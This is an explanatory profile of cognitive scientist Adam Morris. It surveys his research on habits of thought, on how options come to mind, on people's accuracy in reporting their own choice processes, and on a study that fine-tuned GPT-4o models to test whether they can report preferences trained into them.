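# Adam Morris: research on decision-making and introspection in people and language models

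## Who is Adam Morris, and what did he study at Harvard?

Adam Morris is a computational cognitive scientist who writes mathematical models of how minds work and tests them against what people do. On his profile at the forum LessWrong, he gives his subject as decision-making and introspection in humans and in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 2022 and then went to Princeton. His early experiments were about habits, especially those that govern which thoughts occur to a person. He then turned to self-knowledge, studying how often people are right when they explain how they made a choice. Since 2025 he has also studied this question in language models.

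Morris needed to change little in his method to extend his research from people to language models. To check someone's account of how they made a choice, a researcher needs an independent estimate of how they made it, and Morris gets this estimate from the pattern of their choices. The procedure works on anything that can make choices and answer questions about how it made them.

### Career

Morris earned his PhD in Harvard's psychology department, and Harvard's *Doctoral Alumni in Psychology* lists him under 2022. The list also includes Dillon Plunkett, later his co-author on language models. As a student, Morris wrote most often with Fiery Cushman, whom Harvard lists as director of its Moral Psychology Research Laboratory. Cushman may well have supervised the thesis, but the dissertation's catalogue entry doesn't name an adviser. Neurotree's *Fiery A. Cushman, Ph.D* doesn't list Morris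 as a trainee either, though users edit that page, so the omission is weak evidence.

Morris became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton with the psychologist M. J. Crockett. The Crockett Lab says his project studies how aware people are of their own implicit choice mechanisms, and whether training their attention can improve that awareness. A fellowship from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported this work. Its project period ran from April 2023 to March 2026, and the award for the 2024 fiscal year was $78,328. In the proposal, *Self-reflective accuracy across subclinical dimensions of psychopathology*, Morris argued that inaccurate self-reflection seems to accompany several kinds of psychiatric symptoms, but that the field had no objective measure of it. He planned to test whether people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, or more of the traits associated with schizophrenia,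 are worse at describing their own choices, and whether problem drinkers are worse at it when the choice involves alcohol. He also planned to add a final study to a clinical trial of mindfulness for heavy drinkers, to test whether the training improved self-reflection about drinking and whether any such improvement explained a fall in drinking.

Morris's first paper on language models, with Plunkett, Reddy and Jorge Morales, came out in May 2025. He has since received a grant to continue this research from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. In early December 2026, eight months after the NIH fellowship's end date, his profile on the funding site Manifund still listed him at Princeton.

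### Introspection, language models and attribute weights

In this work, introspection means reporting one's own mental or internal process based on access to that process. Suppose a tenant says she picked her flat for the light. She is introspecting if she noticed the light swaying her as she decided. But she may instead have inferred her reason from remembering that all her flats have been bright, or assumed that she is like other people, who tend to want light. Her answer could still be true in those cases, but it would not be introspection.

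A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on many internal numbers, which training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, changing those numbers so that the model behaves more like the examples.

Morris's measure of self-knowledge depends on choices between options that differ in several respects. A home has a size, an amount of light and a level of noise, and an attribute weight is a number for how much one of these features counts in the choice. In the simplest model, a chooser multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the higher score. With invented ratings out of ten, and a negative weight on noise because noise counts against a home, the sum looks like this:

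| | Size | Light | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 2 | −1 | |
| Home A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 24 + 8 − 6 = 26 |
| Home B | 5 | 9 | 2 | 15 + 18 − 2 = 31 |

Home B scores higher. Someone who cared more about space, with weights of 5, 1 and −1, would score the same homes 38 and 32 and choose Home A. Because different weights lead to different choices, a researcher who observes enough choices can estimate the weights that fit them best. In the procedure that Morris described to the NIH, participants first choose between many such options, then say how much weight they gave each attribute and how they combined the attributes. Researchers measure participants' accuracy by how closely these reports match what their choices imply.

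### Habits of thought

Morris's doctoral research came earlier and focused on habits. People keep doing things they know have stopped being good for them, such as driving their usual route to work when it is closed for construction, or reaching for the morning coffee they are trying to give up. Psychologists already had good computational models of habits in outward actions, such as pulling a lever or pressing a button. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) asked whether internal operations, such as setting a certain goal or thinking of a certain option, can become habits too.

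His models belong to reinforcement learning, the mathematics of learning from reward, and they turn on a contrast between two ways of working out what an action is worth. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain it with a driver at a junction. Under model-based planning, the driver knows where a left turn leads and how good it is to be there, and computes the worth of the turn on the spot:

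value of an action = the sum, over every place it might lead, of probability × (reward there + best value available from there)

Under model-free reinforcement learning the driver has no such map. She has learned only that turning left here is good, and she holds that judgement as a single stored number, a "cached" value, which she revises after each outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + best value available next − old value)

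Suppose the stored value of turning left is 4, the learning rate is 0.5, and the turn brings a reward of 10 with no further choices to make. The new value is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. If the road then closes, a planner who hears the news lowers the value of turning left at once. A driver who relies on the stored value doesn't lower it until she has driven up to the barrier a few times, and people recognise that lag as habit. But looking up a stored number takes almost no effort, while planning takes time.

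Experimenters separate planning from habit with a laboratory game called the two-step task. A player first picks left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but on 20% of rounds the screens swap. A second choice on the coloured screen then leads to a payoff. Suppose the player goes left, lands on yellow because of a swap, and wins. A player who plans will go right next time, because right usually leads to yellow, while one who acts on habit will repeat the choice that came before the win and go left again. Real players use a mix of both strategies.

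In the first chapter of his dissertation, Morris found that people keep setting a goal after being rewarded for it, even when they know that the reward has no bearing on the present situation. He had been working on the idea since at least 2015, when he and Cushman published *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. Most researchers treated habit and planning as competing for control of behaviour, but the paper proposed that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. On this view, a person sets off for coffee because seeking coffee has been rewarding before, then works out flexibly which café is open.

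Habit does not control every mental operation, though. The dissertation's third chapter is about "chunked" sequences, which are strings of actions that a person performs as a unit, as in tying shoelaces. They mattered because the psychologists Dezfouli and Balleine had argued that chunks could explain away all the evidence for model-free learning. In the usual two-step task, the winning screen looks the same whichever way the player reached it. A player who performed "left, then left" automatically would learn only that the sequence had led to a reward, and would repeat it. Her behaviour would look like habit, although she had planned her choice of sequence.

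Morris and Cushman changed the game to block this explanation. Payoffs now ran from −5 to 5 points, and each final screen showed which path had led to it, so a planner choosing whole sequences could no longer lose track of the route. The 96 players in the first experiment still tended to repeat a first choice after a good payoff, even when the rare swap had produced it. They also showed signs of planning and of chunking actions into sequences. In the second experiment, with 197 players, each opening choice led to a red screen 20% of the time, so a planner should ignore what happens on red when making the next opening choice. Players did not ignore it, which is a sign of habit. But they quickly repeated the whole pair of actions, the sign of chunking, only after ordinary rounds. If players had been choosing sequences by habit, they would have done this after red rounds too.

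Morris and Cushman concluded that people choose single steps partly by habit and choose sequences by planning. The evidence that people choose sequences by planning comes mostly from the second experiment, from which they excluded 84 people who had not believed what they were told about the red screen. When they fitted competing models to the round-by-round data, the model matching their conclusion clearly fit best in the second experiment but had no support in the first, where the best-fitting model included an influence of habit on sequences too. They trusted the behavioural patterns more than the model fits. That is defensible, but the claim that habit doesn't influence the choice of sequences remains less secure than the existence of model-free learning, for which both experiments provide evidence.

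### How options come to mind

The second chapter, on how people generate options, grew into Morris's best-documented project from his time at Harvard. Laboratory experiments tend to offer people two options, such as fruit or cake, but someone deciding what to have for dinner could choose from thousands of dishes, and only a handful come to mind. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and found that people consider by default the actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggested that this bias exists because it helps people make decisions, and that it then affects other kinds of thinking, such as moral judgement and reasoning about causes.

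A mind still needs a way to find the valuable options without first evaluating everything. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that it uses cached values. Options that have been good on average in the past come to mind with little computation, and planning then compares those few based on the current situation. An early version, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016), reported eight experiments. The version published in *Psychological Science* in 2021, *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, reported nine, with 3,972 US residents.

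A simulation shows why this arrangement is useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's cached value takes no time, working out its actual value in the present context takes 1 unit, and performing it takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action spends 1,000 units thinking and has time to perform only the best one. An agent that never evaluates can act 41 times, each time choosing an action that is usually good. An agent that evaluates only the five actions with the highest cached values spends 30 units on each round of thinking and acting, so it can act about 34 times, each time choosing the best of five promising actions.

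Morris and colleagues varied how closely cached values matched current ones. When the match was perfect, the agent did best by relying on habit alone, because deliberation couldn't improve its choice. When the match was imperfect, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 options, and a shortlist drawn from cached values worked much better than a random one. If acting is very quick and cached values are a good guide, it is better to act often without deliberating. If there are only 20 options and acting takes a long time, evaluating all of them works almost as well as using the shortlist.

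None of this shows that people work that way. To find out, the team had to separate what a person likes in general from what suits the moment, because the two normally go together. In the first experiment, participants recruited online imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid food that had seeds, needed much chewing or was moist. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Immediately afterwards, they listed every dish that had come to mind, up to eight, including any they had rejected at once. Then they rated on seven-point scales how good each dish would be under the doctor's orders and how much they liked it in general.

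The odd restrictions were meant to make the two ratings unrelated, and among the 185 people in the analysis they nearly were (a correlation of 0.07). Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability the figures were 49% and 33%, so people thought of many dishes they could not sensibly eat. Of the dishes they finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% below. Once a dish had come to mind, general liking did not make it more likely to be chosen, and if anything made it slightly less likely.

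A second experiment, with 90 people cooking for a friend on crutches, showed the same pattern. But this pattern could have arisen because people think of what they often eat, and they often eat what they like. So in the third experiment, 105 participants also rated how often they ate each dish. Frequency predicted which dishes came to mind, but only about a third as strongly as liking did.

Because people have a lifetime of other associations with food, the team created new values for the next experiments. Over 132 rounds, participants learned how many points each month of the year was worth, from 1 to 12, assigned at random. The team then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the points no longer mattered. In each of three experiments, with between 324 and 373 people, months that had been worth more were still more likely to come to mind.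 Once a month had come to mind, people chose it or rejected it based on its third letter, and its old points had no detectable effect.

The effect on what came to mind was small, and the p-values, between 0.01 and 0.05, are weak evidence for any one of the three. The seventh experiment, with 1,787 people and a preregistered analysis plan, provides stronger evidence, but its results were mixed. For half the participants, the months they learned lost them points instead of earning them. Better months came to mind more often across all participants, but there was no reliable effect among those who had learned losses. The team left two explanations open. Extreme values of either sign may attract attention, which would have cancelled the effect of value in the losing condition. Or perhaps only gains leave the kind of stored value that brings options to mind.

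In their most striking demonstration, the eighth experiment, 387 participants imagined that someone had offered to cook for them and named either the meal they would most want or the one they would least want. Liked dishes intruded on the search for a disliked one over six times as often as the reverse. This is evidence against the idea that value is just another search term. If it were, people could search for the worst meal as easily as the best, just as a car buyer can filter for cars under $20,000 as easily as for cars over $20,000. However, people may just like more dishes than they dislike. The ninth experiment avoided this problem by using the twelve months again. Good months intruded more than bad ones, but the data came from two separate collections, only one of which was significant by itself, and Morris and colleagues call the result preliminary.

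They also grant that cached value is only part of the mechanism. People can sometimes search memory directly for what a situation demands, such as soup for a sore jaw, though there is no obvious way to search for months whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Separating the process into generating options and then choosing among them is also a simplification, since people often think of a few options, weigh them, and go back for more. Nelle and Cushman (2022) studied this back-and-forth directly in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*.

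All nine experiments relied on participants' reports, made after the decision, of what had come to mind. Morris and colleagues chose this over having participants think aloud, which might have disturbed the decision, and accepted that participants might misremember. They did check that the reports were plausible. People usually reported two to four options, in line with earlier research, and reported more when they had longer to think. These checks can detect a list of implausible length, but they cannot show whether the options on it had actually come to mind.

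## How well do people know how they make their choices?

Morris's experiments on options relied on people's reports of what had gone through their minds. Many psychologists distrust such reports, largely because of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They also argued that when people are asked for a reason, they think of a plausible cause, and this feels to them like introspection.

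### The case against introspection

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about themselves. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may well be right, but a stranger who knows why people generally enjoy parties could have guessed the same. They therefore counted a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the guess of an observer who had a general description of the situation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied this standard in an experiment. Women read a job applicant's file,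 rated her, and estimated how much five details, such as her looks or her having spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, but observers who had never seen the file did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of likeability, sympathy and flexibility, both groups' estimates were nearly useless.

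The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In the job-applicant experiment, the researchers calculated the true effects by comparing groups who had read different versions of the file, so they could not tell whether any individual reader was right about what had influenced her. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking study tests the wrong thing, because a shopper may know how she decided without knowing what caused her to decide that way.

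Nisbett and Wilson also reported some findings that fitted their view less easily. In older studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each piece of information, and in almost all of these studies their answers partly matched the weights that researchers inferred from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to professional training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules he was taught. Morris later studied this kind of report in ordinary people making everyday choices.

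### Measuring the choice and the report

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called the Awareness of Choice Processes task. Participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table shows nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants must wait seven seconds before each choice. They are instructed to pay attention to how they are choosing, but are not told that they will have to report on it. Afterwards they rate how much they cared about each attribute and say whether they used certain shortcuts.

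Most people use shortcuts instead of calculating the full weighted sum. Some consider only one attribute. Others consider several but give them all equal weight. A person may also note only which home is better on an attribute, and not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods including the full sum.

Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full sum, which could make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose a tenant cares equally about size, light and quiet, and chooses the home that wins on more of them. Home A scores 9, 4 and 4 out of ten, and Home B scores 4, 5 and 5. She takes B, which wins on two of the three, although A has the higher total, 17 to 14. A researcher who assumes she adds up the scores will conclude that she cares less about size than about light and quiet, and will wrongly mark her as inaccurate when she says she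 cared about all three equally.

Morris and colleagues therefore fitted all six methods to each person's choices. Their models allow for slips by making the better option likely, though not certain, to win:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how reliably a person follows her own valuations. If she values A 0.5 higher than the other option and β is 4, she chooses A 88% of the time. If β is 0, she chooses it half the time. The researchers then calculated how probable each method was given the person's choices, penalizing flexible methods because they can fit almost any pattern. To get one set of weights per person, they averaged the weights from the six methods, giving the more probable methods more influence. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered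 their weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum.

### How accurate people were

The team ran the task three times, each time with 300 people from a US sample representative for age, race and gender. After exclusions, 237, 251 and 235 remained. In the first study, everyone saw the same pairs of homes. In the second, the team generated new pairs for each person, in case the first result had depended on the particular pairs. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

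| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three most heavily weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the fully correct method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The first row somewhat overstates how well people know how they make their choices. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the average only a little, but when the researchers pool the weights from different people into one analysis, it lowers the strength of the relationship in the first study from 0.65 to 0.44. People could also have scored well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but the third row shows that even among the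 attributes that counted most, people choosing homes knew which had counted for more. People choosing films were less sure.

A correlation can also be high when someone overstates every weight by the same amount. To check for this, the team measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

People knew much less about their method. They named the right method two to three times as often as chance would predict, but more than half of them got at least one shortcut wrong. Those who had used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who had not. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the model fitting, which sometimes misclassified the simulated choosers too.

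### Observers and experts

This evidence does not yet meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because an outsider might have done just as well. Morris and colleagues recruited 300 observers for the home choices and 300 for the film choices, and paired each one with an earlier participant. The observer saw the same pairs of options, waited the same seven seconds, learned what the participant had chosen and pressed the same button. At the end, the observer reported the participant's weights and method. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not.

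The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (roughly 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (roughly 0.32). They were also less likely to name the correct method, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker (p-values of about 0.03). This was a harder test for the participants than Bellows's, because these observers saw everything on the participant's screen, while Bellows's had only a summary of the job applicant's file. But 0.63 is high for a stranger, so much of what people knew about their choices of homes was available to anyone who watched them choose.

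The team described the homes version to decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The 147 who had not already heard of the task underestimated the correlation for the weights, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the average prediction for the share of people who would name the right method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

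### Whether it is introspection

Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of these results. They expected people to be right whenever an influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause, and the size of a home is both. The only result that challenges their view is that people were more accurate than observers. They explained such an advantage by noting that people know private facts about themselves, including how they have reacted to similar things before. A tenant who hates small homes knows this before she makes her first choice, so she can say so afterwards without having observed herself choosing.

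Morris and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they think it is probably not the whole explanation. If people were relying on private theories, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have given more accurate reports, but they did not. Observers who resembled their participant in traits such as age and background should have shared more of the participant's theories, yet they did no better than other observers. These checks are indirect, because people can hate small homes whatever their background and however long they have rented. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they choose and seeing how much the later report adds, but in the Awareness of Choice Processes task people report their weights only after choosing.

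Morris and colleagues propose another way to test whether people are introspecting or relying on a theory about themselves. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, and someone relying only on a theory would have no reason to expect the change. If people could report how the cues had changed their choices, introspection would be the more likely explanation.

The setting was also artificial. Few people choose a home from a table of nine ratings, and when attributes are less explicit, their influence may be harder to notice. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that making people choose more than a hundred times tires them and pushes them towards basing their choices on one attribute. They were criticising older studies, but the concern applies to Morris's task too, because so many of his participants relied on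 one attribute. The accuracy of participants who used several attributes partly answers it. Cash and Oppenheimer's method needs only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes. They found that people whose reports matched their choices better were happier with what they chose.

Nobody knows why some participants described their choices almost perfectly while others did worse than chance. Reasoning ability and scores on an attention test did not reliably predict who would be accurate. Neither did a questionnaire about self-insight, so people who think of themselves as introspective had no clear advantage. Some of the variation is surely noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may also differ in how closely they attend to their own thinking while they choose.

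### Awareness of biases

The studies of homes and films tested influences that people would expect to matter. Nisbett and Wilson's most striking cases involved influences that people would not expect, such as the position of a pair of stockings. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), a one-page conference abstract, reports two studies of less expected influences. Altogether, 727 participants completed tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases, then reported whether and how the bias had influenced them. The biases included anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself, and the halo effect, in which liking a person improves one's opinion of their other qualities.

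Across the tasks, the correlation between people's reports and the actual influence of the biases was between 0.3 and 0.45. Morris and colleagues conclude that people are not inherently unaware of their biases, and that many participants showed near-perfect awareness. The average is still modest, as the reports accounted for roughly 9% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people (the squares of those correlations). The abstract mentions no observers, so some of this accuracy could have come from general knowledge about which biases tend to be strong.

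### Missing what happens in one's own mind

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their studies could not show that people were incapable of accurate reports. They wrote that researchers would first have to try such things as alerting people to watch their own thinking, or coaching them in how to do it. Morris (2025) takes up this possibility in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting the passes in a basketball video fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking onto the court. People who aren't counting see the gorilla easily. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Morris proposes that people miss many of their own mental processes in the same way, because their attention is elsewhere, and that they could become conscious of them.

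He doesn't extend this to everything in the mind. Someone estimating how common murder is may judge by how easily examples come to mind, and Morris thinks she could learn to notice that she does this. He doesn't expect her to observe how her memory retrieves the examples, or how her visual system computes depth. But people may be able to introspect on more than he expects. In a conference talk, *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) reported that people could successfully introspect on three classic biases in visual perception, which most researchers had assumed was impossible.

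The gorilla comparison has become less secure. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually measure inattentional blindness by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, a measure they call notoriously biased. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reported for the British Psychological Society that new work has found signs of awareness in people who say they saw nothing. Morris allows that people may see the gorilla dimly or forget it at once, and that the same may be true of their thoughts. In that case, his practical prediction that attention improves reports could still be right, but the improvement would not show that an unconscious process had become conscious.

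Much of the support for his idea comes from therapy and meditation. Cognitive behavioural therapists teach patients to notice automatic thoughts, meditation teachers say something similar about mindfulness, and people who practise either often report that they know their own minds better. Morris gives these reports little weight because "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence." The experiments he cites are more objective but indirect. In one line of research, people who attended to their automatic attitudes towards social groups could predict their scores on a test of those attitudes. In another, feedback on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy improved their confidence judgements, first in a visual task and then in a memory task they hadn't practised. Guided interviews about inner experience made people more likely to notice when an experimenter secretly swapped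 the option they had chosen for another. In each case, people may only have become better at inferring what was going on in their minds.

According to Morris, a proper test would require researchers to take a process that people normally can't report, get them to attend to it, and check whether their reports came closer to the objective evidence. One candidate is the mere exposure effect, in which people like things more after seeing them repeatedly. They usually deny that familiarity influenced them. The effect disappears when all the repetitions come in one unbroken run, which hardly anyone would guess. A person who correctly reported that familiarity had influenced her except when the repetitions were unbroken would therefore probably have observed the influence rather than guessed it.

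Just telling people to look inward is unlikely to be enough. The mental events are faint and may last less than a tenth of a second, and people have to watch for them while also making the choice. Describing a single moment can take half an hour, even with an interviewer's guidance. Some discoveries are also unwelcome. Morris suggests that attention training should give people practice at noticing subtle experiences while they do something else, teach them to catch themselves when they start theorising, and help them face what they would rather not find.

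Researchers could use the choice task to test whether such training works. A mindfulness course includes no information about how much weight someone gives to fuel economy when choosing a car, so if people reported their weights more accurately after taking one, they probably would not have learned the answer from the course. The training might still have made them better at inferring their reasons from their past choices. In that case it should also help observers interpret someone else's choices, so Morris suggests training both the people who make the choices and the observers, then checking whether people improve more at reporting on themselves than at interpreting others.

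## Can language models report preferences they learned from examples?

People can sometimes describe their choices correctly by guessing from what most people like. Researchers can't easily give a person new and unusual preferences to rule this out, but they can give them to a language model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on thousands of choices that followed random attribute weights, then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

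Dillon Plunkett conceived the project, ran the experiments and did the statistics. Morris helped design the experiments, advised on the statistics and drafted the paper with Plunkett. Keerthi Reddy also worked on the design, and Jorge Morales supervised the project and obtained the funding. The paper's list of contributions doesn't include who suggested using multi-attribute choice, but Morris probably did, because the procedure is close to the one he had used with people.

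The project built on two earlier studies. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could. This worked only on simple tasks, and a model could succeed by computing its answer internally and reporting it, without any information about why it would answer that way. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no example contained that description. Plunkett's team adapted this method to ask for exact weights instead of a broad tendency.

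### Giving a model new preferences

The team created 100 imaginary agents, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth buys condos, for instance, and Thor buys refrigerators. An agent's options always differ in the same five attributes, and the team drew a target weight for each attribute at random from between −100 and 100. To put square feet and decibels on the same footing, the team rescaled each attribute by its range. With invented numbers, one of Macbeth's choices might look like this:

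| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Natural light | Quiet | Walkability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −40 | 90 | 20 | −70 | 50 | |
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −35 |
| Condo B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 70 |

Macbeth buys Condo B, which is smaller, darker and noisier but has higher ceilings.

The training data contained 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. Each example described two options and gave the letter of the one the agent would pick, but never mentioned the weights. The team used characters partly because developers often train models to deny having preferences of their own. In later experiments they dropped the characters, told the model to make its own choices, and got similar results.

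After this training, each model made 50 new choices as Macbeth, and the team used logistic regression to estimate the model's learned weights from those choices. The learned weights can differ from the target weights, because a model may learn Macbeth's preferences imperfectly. If a model has learned to ignore walkability, for example, an accurate report would give walkability a weight of zero, whatever the target was. The team therefore compared the models' reports with the learned weights.

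To get a report, the team showed the model another pair of condos and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The prompt told the model not to give its decision, because the team wanted it to be in the position of choosing but with no written choice from which to infer its reasons. They asked ten times for each agent and averaged the answers to get the reported weights.

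This design rules out several ways the model could answer correctly without self-knowledge. It can't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. It can't repeat weights it has read, because the training examples contained only choices. It also can't look for a pattern in its earlier choices, because the team put every choice and every report in a separate context window, the text a model can read while it answers.

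Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current evidence does not establish introspection in the strong sense, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. They point out that the model has an advantage over an outsider who sees only a single conversation, but that an outsider who can collect many of its choices can also estimate the weights, as Plunkett's team did.

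### How accurate the reports were

The correlations in the first four rows are for the agents with random weights. Those in the last two rows are from a later experiment on preferences that the team had not trained into the models.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Base models' reports and learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
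| Reported and learned weights after introspection training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports of existing preferences, before introspection training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports of existing preferences, after introspection training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both models learned the agents' preferences well and could report them with moderate accuracy. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so a model's answer about any one attribute could still be badly wrong.

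The base models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini before any of this fine-tuning, answered the same questions, and their reports had almost no relationship to the learned weights. This check was necessary because the fine-tuned models had not adopted the target weights perfectly. If a model had kept some of its original preference for large condos, it could have been partly right by guessing what most people like. Because the base models did so poorly, the fine-tuned models must have got their accuracy from the fine-tuning.

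Plunkett's team next tried to improve the reports through introspection training. They fine-tuned the models again on one correct report for each of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50. Then they swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to about 0.75 for agents whose weights the models had never seen in a report.

The team used the target weights as the correct answers in this training, although the learned weights would have been more accurate. They worried that differences between a model's learned weights and the target weights reflected common-sense preferences, such as a preference for large condos. If so, training on the learned weights might have improved the scores just by teaching the model to report those preferences.

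Some of the improvement may have come from the models learning how to answer the question. The prompt asked how "heavily" the model had weighted each attribute. A model that strongly avoids high ceilings might answer 90, because ceiling height mattered a lot, when the team would count −90 as correct. Fifty worked examples would clear up that misunderstanding without giving the model any more access to its own decision-making. If so, introspection training achieved less than it seems to have, and the models started with more self-knowledge than a correlation of 0.54 suggests.

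### Preferences the models already had

Developers do not usually know what preferences a model has picked up, so training that worked only for deliberately implanted ones would be of little use. In the third experiment, the team created 100 new agents with new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, but gave the models no examples of the agents' choices. Each model made 100 choices for each agent, based on whatever it already assumed about the character, and then reported its weights. Introspection training on the original 100 agents raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

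This result shows that the training has some wider effect, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for random weights. A model that uses common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal can also use it to describe the choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) suggest this explanation in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* for a similar pattern in the open models they used to repeat the first experiment.

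Common sense could easily explain the models' accuracy before introspection training. It explains the improvement less well, because the weights in the training examples were random, which should have made the models less likely to guess what a typical buyer would want. But if the examples also taught the models how to use the scale, reports based on common sense would have become more accurate too.

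### Comparison with people

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlation of 0.75 is similar to the highest found in people, about 0.80. The team has since described 0.75 as around the upper bound of human accuracy in tasks like this. But people choosing homes in Morris's study were more accurate on average than the trained models. Their average correlation was 0.80 in the first homes experiment, which is the source of the team's figure, and 0.86 in the second.

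However, the two sets of figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and then took the average. The model figures come from one analysis that pools the attributes of all 100 agents. Suppose one person gives ratings between 0 and 20 and another gives ratings between 60 and 100, though they care about the attributes equally. Each person's correlation could be perfect, but pooling their answers would lower the correlation because the same rating means something different for each of them.

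When Morris and colleagues pooled their human data, which allows a closer comparison with the models, the coefficients ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The models were near the bottom of this range before introspection training and matched the best human result afterward.

The comparison is still rough. The people had no practice at reporting weights, so it is fairer to compare them with the models before introspection training. They also rated nine attributes, once each, while the models rated five and the team averaged ten reports from each model. On the other hand, people could have guessed many of their own preferences because these were ordinary, while the models' weights were random and could not be guessed this way.

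### What the team claimed

The paper's first version had a longer title, which ended "and Improve with Training." In its abstract, the authors proposed to develop models' capacity to "introspect and explain their own functioning." The second version has a shorter title, and its abstract no longer uses the word "introspect." This change brought the abstract closer to the body of the first version, where the authors had already said they were agnostic about whether the models introspected. The models might instead have been reporting cached self-knowledge, a stored fact about how they choose. The authors called their method introspection training because the prompts asked for introspection.

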